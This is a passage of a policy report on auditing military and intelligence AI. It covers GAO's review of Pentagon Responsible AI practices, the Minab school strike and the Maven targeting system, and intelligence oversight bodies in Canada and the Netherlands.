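GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the review, lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies among them. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

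Four of the ten officials who replied said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. This is a serious gap, because contractors build what the requirements specify. If the requirements for a targeting tool don't include a way to switch it off, the Pentagon may have to pay extra to add one later, or do without.

Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). That may explain part of the uncertainty, which would be much harder to excuse in a system already in use.

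Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and four said theirs had not. The six teams had at least looked for risks, so their answers should not be counted as the bad results. The other four may have safe systems or may not have searched very hard. The survey cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, so an auditor would have to read each team's risk assessment and then test the system.

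All ten organisations had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards regular oversight activities.

Officials also described practical obstacles in the survey. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many of the most sensitive projects are likely to be. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models. A military service in this position cannot give an auditor contextual access because it lacks that access itself, so it may need to write audit rights into its contracts.

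The central team meant to help was short of staff. The Pentagon authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials thought the team was unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was being reorganised. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon said the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

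GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials believed the real total was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of the department's AI uses. It therefore does not show that 40% of the Pentagon's AI projects ignore the tenets. The findings about the vacant posts and the idle council are more reliable because they do not depend on the sample.

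GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email, but GAO told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October 2026. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. An official who disregards them is therefore ignoring advice from senior leaders, but may not be breaking a rule.

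### The case for speed

The Pentagon's leadership has a different worry, that the United States is in an AI race. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The department argues that AI will redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade, and it wants an "AI-first" force across the department.

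GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the strategy's instruction to "weaponize learning speed" and to treat adoption rates and the length of each development cycle as decisive. On this reasoning, a slow approval process is a danger because an enemy may field a better system first. Pete Hegseth, the secretary who signed the strategy, said in a speech that month that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

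The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the areas where the department now treats barriers as "operational risks". The strategy also changed the meaning of Responsible AI, which, according to GAO, now includes using models free from any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications.

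The concern about delay is partly justified. The FBI's council took 40 days to approve a project while the rules were stable, but left others waiting for months when the rules changed. Troops may be in more danger if they lack a useful tool because a committee has not met. But the Pentagon originally argued that Responsible AI would speed up adoption, because people would adopt systems sooner if they had good reason to trust them.

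The argument is much weaker for testing. If testers find that a target-recognition model fails at dusk, a unit does not have to find out in combat, where the mistake may kill someone and the unit may stop trusting the tool. Adoption rates and cycle times do not measure this benefit, and both may even improve when someone cancels a test. The strategy also calls for measures of how AI affects the mission, which could reveal the harm a bad model does, but only if somebody records its errors.

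The five principles and the six tenets both rest on memoranda, so the board could apparently waive either for a project it considered too slow. Auditors could then no longer assess the project against the waived criteria. The board cannot waive Section 3334m or the inspectors general's legal power to conduct audits, because both come from Congress.

### Limits on the auditors

GAO has particular difficulty auditing intelligence agencies. Under Intelligence Community Directive 114, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2011, agencies should generally cooperate with GAO but should not normally give it information for reviews of core intelligence activities. These activities include collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and funding. The reasoning is that the intelligence committees in Congress already oversee this work.

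A model that scores people as possible threats would very probably count as an analytical technique. GAO could therefore ask the agency about its AI training courses or vacant posts, but would have little chance of obtaining the model, its data or a sample of its mistakes. The two intelligence agencies in the 2025 survey answered questions about governance, which is easier to discuss. The committees in Congress can demand more, but they hold hearings and read reports and are not equipped to test software.

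Inspectors general are in a better position because they work inside the department and can examine its secrets, though their access has limits too. For instance, the Secretary of Defense can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must then give Congress the reasons.

Both kinds of auditor have so far relied heavily on what officials told them about their own work. The Treasury Office of Inspector General acknowledges this. Its auditors checked some statements against emails and meeting minutes, but they had to accept the officials' word that the Director had not consulted them on 14 provisions. In the Pentagon survey, GAO questioned people who helped build the systems.

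Such answers may be enough to establish whether a meeting took place, but they are much less reliable as evidence about a model. A manager may sincerely believe that analysts check every alert before acting on it, and only the logs would show that they usually approve alerts within a few seconds. Nobody can give the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, unless someone has measured it.

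Auditors who wanted to test models would also need technical staff, who are scarce throughout government. The Justice Department's chief AI officer told its inspector general that recruiting and keeping such people was the department's biggest difficulty with AI, because private firms pay far more. FBI officials said that many candidates with the right skills fail the background investigation. Auditors of secret systems would have to recruit from the same small group of people who have the skills and can pass the investigation.

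The Pentagon does not fully know who its AI staff are. In an earlier review, GAO asked it to set a timetable for defining and identifying them. The department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but as of September 2025 it had provided no further information. This matters to auditors, who need someone at the department to explain how a system works and supply the right records.

In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO also found that the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from their purchases, such as which terms on testing or data rights had worked. An office could therefore sign a contract that prevents auditors from examining a model without knowing that another office had negotiated better terms.

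### The proposal for an independent board

Some reformers, including the Just Security contributors, would give the task to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or a similar new body. Unlike an inspector general, the board is outside the agencies it reviews, and it has a right to classified documents about the kinds of surveillance programmes that GAO has trouble examining.

Congress would first have to widen the board's authority, which covers efforts to protect the country from terrorism. That would include a model used to score terrorist suspects, but not one used to find foreign spies or identify military targets.

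More basically, the board may be unable to function. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The board may not have had a quorum since, and without one it cannot formally open a new review or issue a report as a board.

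A law that made the board responsible for AI audits would therefore also have to protect its members from dismissal, if the courts allow Congress to do that. Otherwise a president who disliked an audit could stop the next one by removing the members who had to approve it.

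## The Minab school strike: what an audit of a targeting system would have had to check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. American forces were attacking an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school. During the campaign, they used the Maven Smart System, a program that uses AI to help find targets and choose weapons.

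Even if auditors had tested the model rather than relying only on interviews and paperwork, they would probably have missed what went wrong at Minab, because the main fault reported so far was a wrong database entry that people had several chances to correct.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so accounts of what happened inside the military come mostly from unnamed officials. An early, detailed account appeared in the New York Times on 11 March, and the Oman Observer reprinted it as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The physical evidence is public, including satellite images that show how the site changed over the years. According to Just Security, the research group Bellingcat matched a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile to the neighbouring base on the same date, and munitions experts thought photographed fragments were consistent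 with Tomahawk parts. Of the countries in the war, only the United States uses Tomahawks.

President Trump initially blamed Iran. By July, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that AI could have generated the images of missile fragments, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters running the war, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In September the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

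Sources also give different death tolls. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. Iranian officials had earlier said that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, while Bloomberg refers to more than 120 children. Some of the confusion may arise because 168 is the number of children killed in one account and the total number of dead in another. The Pentagon has not released a count of its own.

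### What Maven does

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes Maven, made by the software company Palantir, as a data-fusion and decision-support program, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers act on it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that military staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and that work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

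Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven, but accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters because a point of interest is a place for an analyst to study, while a target is a place an officer may decide to bomb. An auditor could settle the question by using the logs to trace what staff did with each of the model's suggestions.

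The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on every strike, but Klare cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Both statements can be true if commanders approve targets that Maven proposes. An audit would then have to cover the approvals as well as the proposals.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases, which other people maintain. Similarly, a satellite navigation device with an old map can calculate a perfect route to a bridge that no longer exists, and a test of its calculations would find nothing wrong.

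### From database entry to launch

The school building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. The Times found that the nearby watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The school had a website and was active on social media. It is not clear exactly when the school opened.

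The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed its data to Central Command. The Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. Pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the fence, so their age does not fully explain the mistake. To correct the label, someone also had to compare them with older pictures and change the entry. Semafor notes that staff who relied on the old data without making that comparison were unlikely to question the military label.

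An auditor would need the date of the newest image behind each target and, separately, the date someone last reviewed the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" for years. If each revalidation changed only the review date, the entry would have looked recent while the evidence behind it got older.

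According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. The information never reached commanders. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB either. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

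An auditor would ask who could correct the database and what happened to every proposed correction. In this case the official log might contain nothing, because the analyst used a different tool. The auditor would have to compare both systems, and would probably learn of the second only by interviewing analysts. This requires contextual access, and complete access to Claude's parameters would not have improved the auditor's chance of finding the note.

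The next opportunity came shortly before the war. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's reporting for Xinhua, both MIDB and MARS carried clear notices that staff must update information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the ones they considered most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and did not update many lower-priority sites, including the one in Minab. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. The Pentagon has not confirmed this account.

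An auditor should ask for a log of who dismissed each warning, when and why, and check how many were dismissed in total. If officers had overridden 5 warnings out of 500, the auditor could question them about each one, but 490 overrides would mean the warnings were no longer working as a control, however good the reason for any single override.

Officers at Central Command then used the DIA's data, which they were supposed to check, to create the coordinates for the strike. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite imagery. Staff can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign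 would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it in this case.

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person approving can see something that might change the decision. An officer who sees the database label, the coordinates and a picture taken seven years earlier may approve the target carefully and still be wrong. An auditor would therefore need to know what was on the screen and how long each review took, and would need a copy of the target file as it stood at approval. If staff correct the entry after a strike without keeping the earlier version, nobody can establish what the officer saw.

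The missile hit the school at about the time other strikes hit the base. The mistake closely resembles one from 1999, when an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA gave the military outdated and erroneous data. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because staff were spread too thin.

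### Whether AI was at fault

Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as a common human mistake in war. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Later reporting gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg account based on officials familiar with the investigation. The officials said investigators found a chain of failures that included the outdated intelligence, the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The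 Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats this question as unsettled, and no published finding has answered it since.

*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike. If a developer cannot find out how a customer used its model, an audit of the developer will not reveal it either. The auditor would need the military's own records.

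These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a system can contribute to a mistake even if it makes no errors itself. Suppose that analysts can re-verify 100 targets a day and officers can plan 100 strikes a day, so every target gets checked. If new software lets the officers plan 1,000 strikes a day and the number of analysts stays the same, nine in ten targets go unchecked. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days of the war and that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

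Commanders might have demanded just as many targets without Maven, and the Belgrade strike shows that stale data can lead to deaths even when no AI is involved. An auditor could compare how many targets staff planned and how many they re-verified each day, before and after Maven became available. If the gap widened, speed was probably part of the problem. If it was always wide, the main problem was staffing and command.

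Testing the model alone would very probably have missed the fault at Minab. Testers might have shown an image-recognition model thousands of photographs and found that it distinguished schools from barracks very well. But no one has reported that such a model misidentified a current picture of this site. Testers might also have checked whether Maven displayed the database correctly, and it would have passed because the wrong label was in the database itself.

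To find the fault, auditors would have had to compare entries on the target list with fresh evidence from outside it. If 50 targets on a list of 1,000 were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, which would be enough to show that the list was unreliable. If only one were wrong, the chance of finding it would be 6%. Auditors could improve their odds by starting with the targets that have the oldest images, but sampling cannot clear every target, so they would also have to check that staff re-verify each one before a strike.

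### The unpublished investigation

After a strike, the military assesses the damage in stages. According to Cohen's sources, staff completed the first two stages within a week and found that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. They almost always do this promptly after a noteworthy strike, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked them to.

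The Pentagon instead gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together because the agencies involved in the strike should not investigate it. Another of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. The official's reason is fair, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data, but its analysts' review could still have served as evidence if someone else judged the agency's conduct.

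The arrangement was weaker in how the findings were handled. The general submitted them in April to Central Command, whose officers had approved the target, and Central Command then kept them. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. Other sources told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders who were still bombing Iran might have used that information to avoid another mistake.

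The sources also described why the DIA might be cautious. A year earlier, it had found that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted the President. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. This may not have influenced the Minab inquiry, but it gave the agency a strong reason not to volunteer another unwelcome assessment.

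Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to keep it from happening again. Kaine asked how analysts can report concerns about a target, what happens to a target after they do, and who still had to approve the report. The Pentagon could answer these questions without describing how Maven works, and it is hard to see how the answers would help an enemy. It had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

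Lawyers have had to reach their conclusions without the findings. The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to do so. The Asser Institute goes further and considers the lack of precautions so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk of an unlawful attack. That argument depends heavily on what each person knew, so publishing the override logs would make it much stronger or weaker.

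### The inspector general's evaluation

On 13 May, the Pentagon's inspector general published a report on the department's programme for preventing civilian deaths (DoD Inspector General, 2026, DOWIG-2026-084). The fieldwork ran from October 2024 to September 2025, before the Minab strike, so the report does not investigate that strike. It examined the programme's staff, policies and tools, and did not test targeting software.

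The programme began in August 2022 with an action plan that listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. Several relate directly to what went wrong at Minab. Officials were to improve knowledge of the civilian surroundings of targets, reduce misidentification, and train "red teams", independent groups that challenge the assumptions behind a plan. The evaluators requested information, checked the replies against documents, visited two sites and met nine outside organisations.

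They found progress until February 2025. The department had issued policies, hired staff and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support its commands. The report's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete, but its appendix lists six and five. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed closing or sharply reducing the centre, and the Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the policy behind it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the programme stopped anyway. The steering committee did not meet again, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a shared database of civilian harm. The department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives by the deadline.

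The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not set standard levels of confidence that intelligence must reach before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. Without them, an auditor can establish that an officer thought a building was probably military, but has no criterion for deciding whether "probably" was enough.

The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have and follow. A separate law requires it to run the centre, which no longer had some of the tools it needed for its legal duties. The evaluators did not find that the department had broken the law or establish that the cuts caused the strike. The connection is plausible, however. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), Hegseth cut the civilian harm teams by 90%. These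 teams helped to confirm that targets were military and to draw up "no strike" lists, which included schools.

The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample guidance and training materials, and that the department's policy office write a plan for complying with the two laws. Both recommendations were unresolved when the report came out. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department already complied because it had appointed the official the first law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. The evaluators answered that appointing the official was not enough, because the law also requires that official to oversee compliance with a detailed policy.

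The Joint Staff wanted the evaluators to delete several conclusions, including one that the steering committee had no reliable system for tracking progress. The Joint Staff said it had verified what the commands reported. The evaluators kept the conclusion because the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence and they could not check its claim in the tracking system. Policy officials had refused to let them use that system or observe a steering committee meeting, even though an inspector general has a legal right to information.

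The office's independence is also a concern. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled that September that dismissing Storch and seven colleagues was unlawful, but did not reinstate them. The dismissal does not appear to have silenced the office's evaluators, who still produced a critical report and refused to soften its main findings. But it may have affected which subjects the office chose to examine, which is harder for an outsider to detect.

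The timing may matter more. The evaluators shared their preliminary findings with the Joint Staff in July 2025 and sent out a draft report on 30 September, five months before the strike. The replies arrived in December and January, and the public saw the report more than ten weeks after the children died. Officials had blacked out unclassified passages that they considered unsuitable for release outside the executive branch. An audit law could require auditors to send Congress an urgent warning when they find that a safeguard against killing civilians has stopped working, without waiting for the final report.

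### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity, and Central Command has strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

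These changes address the right problem. The school had a website, a sports field and its own entrance, so an automatic comparison with public sources might well have flagged it. AI is also well suited to this task, because a program can compare thousands of entries with new images far faster than analysts can, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of someone's time.

But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If an analyst confirms that a flagged building is a school but nobody updates the official entry, the same error may reappear in any other program that uses that entry. More flags also do not help if commanders ignore them. CNN's sources said that the databases already contained warnings before the strike and that senior officers bypassed them to save time.

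Staffing is another limit. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work. Software can direct the remaining analysts to the most doubtful entries, but someone still has to examine them.

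An auditor could test the new arrangements with the Minab case. The auditor would first load the school's entry as it stood on 27 February into the updated system, with the real name and location disguised, and see whether Maven flags it. The auditor would then show the flagged entry to officers during an exercise, among several hundred others and with a deadline, and record whether any of them can approve it without new imagery or a written reason.

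## Intelligence watchdogs in Canada, the Netherlands and Britain

Three independent bodies outside the intelligence services have a legal right to inspect secret records: Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), the Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). At the Pentagon, by contrast, officials refused to let the inspector general's evaluators use the system that tracked work on civilian harm. The three bodies come closer than any other institution to auditing secret AI. All of them have begun to examine software as well as surveillance, but none appears to have published a test of how often an AI model is wrong.

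### Canada: access to the systems themselves

Unlike a US inspector general, NSIRA reviews national security and intelligence work across the whole federal government, so it can follow a system, or the data behind it, from one agency to another. By law it has "full and timely access" to all information the agencies hold, including classified material and confidential legal advice, except Cabinet confidences, which are the records of ministers' collective discussions and the papers officials write for them.

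This exception would rarely hide how a model works. If testers found that a model was wrong in one case in ten, NSIRA could read their results. But if ministers then approved the model in Cabinet, NSIRA could not see what officials had told them about the errors. An ethical audit has to establish who accepted a known risk, and for the most important systems that may well be a minister.

NSIRA opened a review of AI on 27 October 2025 with a letter to the Prime Minister and twelve other ministers. NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, writes in *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that reviewers will study how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. The results should identify gaps and risks and give NSIRA a baseline for later reviews. Copies of the letter went to the heads of the spy agencies and of bodies less obviously connected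 to intelligence, such as the Canadian Food Inspection Agency.

Reviewers can ask for documents, interviews, surveys and access to systems. Deschamps adds that they "may" independently inspect some technical systems, so it is unclear whether NSIRA will run any model. If it looks only at definitions and governance, the review will resemble the American audits.

In January 2026, the Canadian Press described some of the AI tools that Canada's intelligence agencies use or plan to try, in an article republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy and freedom-of-information group. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates espionage and terrorism, planned to try using AI to transcribe recordings and to translate and examine documents. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's cyberspy agency, uses machine learning to detect threats on networks and classify malicious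 software. CSIS said that people always review its AI's output. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) could check this by comparing a sample of machine translations with the originals and counting how many of the errors analysts had corrected.

NSIRA has also created the technical assurance review, a shorter kind of review that suits this work better. It examines a single system, application, process or activity through independent technical analysis. NSIRA introduced the method in two letters dated 30 July 2025, one about an activity at CSIS (*Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS)*, 2025) and one about an activity at CSE (*Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Communications Security Establishment (CSE) Activity*, 2025). In both, NSIRA states that the review "will require direct or directed access to technical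 systems", which is firmer than the wording for the AI review.

NSIRA does not define the two kinds of access in the letters. Presumably, reviewers with direct access operate the system themselves, while those with directed access tell agency staff how to operate it. With directed access, reviewers need less training and are less likely to damage a live system. But the operator may know which searches work well, so the reviewers should choose the test cases and watch the operator run them.

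According to NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026), the agency made these reviews permanent after a pilot in 2025. It opened another at CSE in February 2026. The three letters are public but do not name the activities under review, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involves AI. NSIRA does not appear to have published findings from the technical reviews or from the AI review, which was 13 months old in early December 2026.

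### A Dutch audit of automated searches

The Dutch committee has published much more. It checks whether the civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) intelligence services obey the law. Its report no. 74, CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2021), examined commercial software for open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence from publicly available sources. An employee enters a name or telephone number, and the software searches up to hundreds of sources at once. It can then draw a person's network of contacts or show their movements on a map.

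Besides news sites and social media, these sources include data stolen by hackers and location data that phone apps generate through advertising, which most people would not call public. Vendors may merge such material into a single dataset with billions of records. CTIVD did not describe the tools as AI, but an auditor would have to ask much the same questions about an AI model bought from a supplier.

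CTIVD asked whether the services understood the tools and the origin of the data well enough to comply with the law. It interviewed staff from several teams, read policies, work instructions and documents about the tools, and studied commercial products. The audit covered July 2020 to March 2021 and concentrated on what the services did before using a tool, not on individual searches. Poor records limited the audit from the start. The services did not always log open-source searches that found nothing, so the committee could not properly check whether staff had used the right legal power.

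The criteria came from the Dutch intelligence law of 2017. Article 18 allows the services to process data only for a specific purpose, and only if the processing is necessary and the intrusion is proportionate. CTIVD found that both services had examined how useful the tools would be but had not weighed the effect on people's rights before introducing them. Under Article 24, the heads of the services must also take technical, staffing and organisational measures to keep data processing lawful. The services had taken some, such as restricting the tools to designated staff, but had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand.

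The services did better on two other requirements. Article 23 obliges them to protect secrets and the people who help them, and they had carefully assessed whether using a tool could expose an operation or an employee. Article 60 forbids automated decisions based on automated data analysis, and the services took no action against anyone based on a search alone. An employee first wrote a report on the results, which the service usually combined with other information.

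The law also requires the services to label data with its reliability or source, and to promote accuracy. Staff named the underlying sources in their reports and, if they doubted a result, compared it with another tool or source. CTIVD welcomed this but considered it insufficient, because the services had not adequately assessed the sources' reliability before starting to use the tools. The origin of merged datasets and commercial location data was especially hard to verify, and vendors can be reluctant to explain how they put the data together.

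CTIVD noted that searching many sources can improve accuracy, since one result can confirm another. This only works if the sources are independent. If three datasets copied the same wrong address from one leak, the tool would show three matches and the analyst might become more confident in the mistake. CTIVD did not report a test for such errors, but an auditor could run one by searching for 200 people whose accounts and addresses the service had already confirmed and counting the false matches.

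It also found problems in the rules on permission. Staff need permission for a "systematic" search, one that will foreseeably give a more or less complete picture of some aspects of a person's private life. Under AIVD policy, a single search on a target's name was never systematic. But one search with these tools could return hundreds of facts, though the policy may have been reasonable for an ordinary search engine. The MIVD had also decided that collecting "business information" about fighters was never systematic, an exception with no basis in law.

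The MIVD had used the tools for systematic searches under 73 permissions, and the AIVD under one. The MIVD used the tools routinely while the AIVD was still testing them, and one permission could cover several people, so these counts are not evidence that the MIVD was more careless.

CTIVD concluded that neither service understood the tools and their sources well enough. It recommended a clearer legal basis with stronger safeguards, and asked the services to take careful data processing into account when choosing and buying tools, preferably under a joint policy. The MIVD deleted its exception for fighters during the investigation. Ministers sent parliament the report with a letter in February 2022, as listed on AIVD's page *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT*. Four years later, the services cited the report in their own defence in a dispute over whether leaked data can count as public.

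### Bulk datasets and AI in 2026

That dispute arose from a larger audit, CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026). A bulk dataset is a large collection of personal data, most of it about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. Examples include a telephone company's subscriber list and airline passenger records. The services use these datasets, for instance, to find out who owns a phone number or to look for unknown threats.

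This time CTIVD searched the services' systems itself. It also read internal documents, interviewed staff, and followed some datasets, chosen by risk, from preparation to deletion. It agreed that bulk data was very important to the services' work and found the legal safeguards adequate, but the services often failed to apply them.

The most serious problems concerned access. Some datasets are so sensitive that only certain teams may use them, and a manager must approve the search terms for the strictest category. CTIVD found several cases in which employees unlawfully had access to restricted data. The logs recorded who had searched for what, but often did not show whether that person was entitled to search at the time, because access rules changed and staff moved between departments. They also did not distinguish between looking at data and using it further.

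The services had also missed some deadlines for deciding whether to delete data. CTIVD found bulk data at the MIVD that nobody was managing and that had no valid end date. CTIVD could not establish which datasets were involved, and the MIVD destroyed the data during the investigation. That ended the breach but may have made it harder to find out how the breach happened.

On the positive side, CTIVD found no prohibited data, such as medical records, in its sample, and found that the services judged the sensitivity of datasets consistently. It also saw no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it studied, but it does not describe testing the algorithms, so this does not show that they were accurate.

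CTIVD says little about AI directly, but it warns that AI and other automated analysis may make bulk data both more useful and more intrusive. It also found that some departments did not apply the rules on bulk data when they used data to "support" the services' work, for example by improving models or applications. CTIVD judged this unlawful because the law contains no exception for such uses.

*Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD*, an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, infers that the services appear to be training their own AI on citizens' data. This is plausible, but CTIVD did not say what kind of models the services trained or whether they used any personal data to do so. The ministers responsible say the datasets contain mainly technical data and very little personal data. An auditor could settle the question by tracing which datasets the services used to train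 each model.

The ministers answered CTIVD's thirteen recommendations on 1 July in AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). According to an internal memo published with the reply, thirteen is an exceptionally large number for CTIVD.

| Recommendation | Ministers' answer |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Stop bulk datasets going unrecognised, and clarify the definition | Accepted, but they will reconsider the definition itself only in the new intelligence law |
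| 3. Bring data together under stronger central control | Accepted, and work has begun |
| 4. Set rules on when to assess several datasets together | Rejected |
| 5. Treat data as non-public if its public status is uncertain | Largely accepted |
| 6 and 7. Improve access controls and logs | Accepted, but the detail in the logs will depend on what is feasible |
| 8. Trace how data contributes to intelligence | They will study the options |
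| 9. Bring "supporting" uses within the law | Accepted, with a possible legal basis in the new law |
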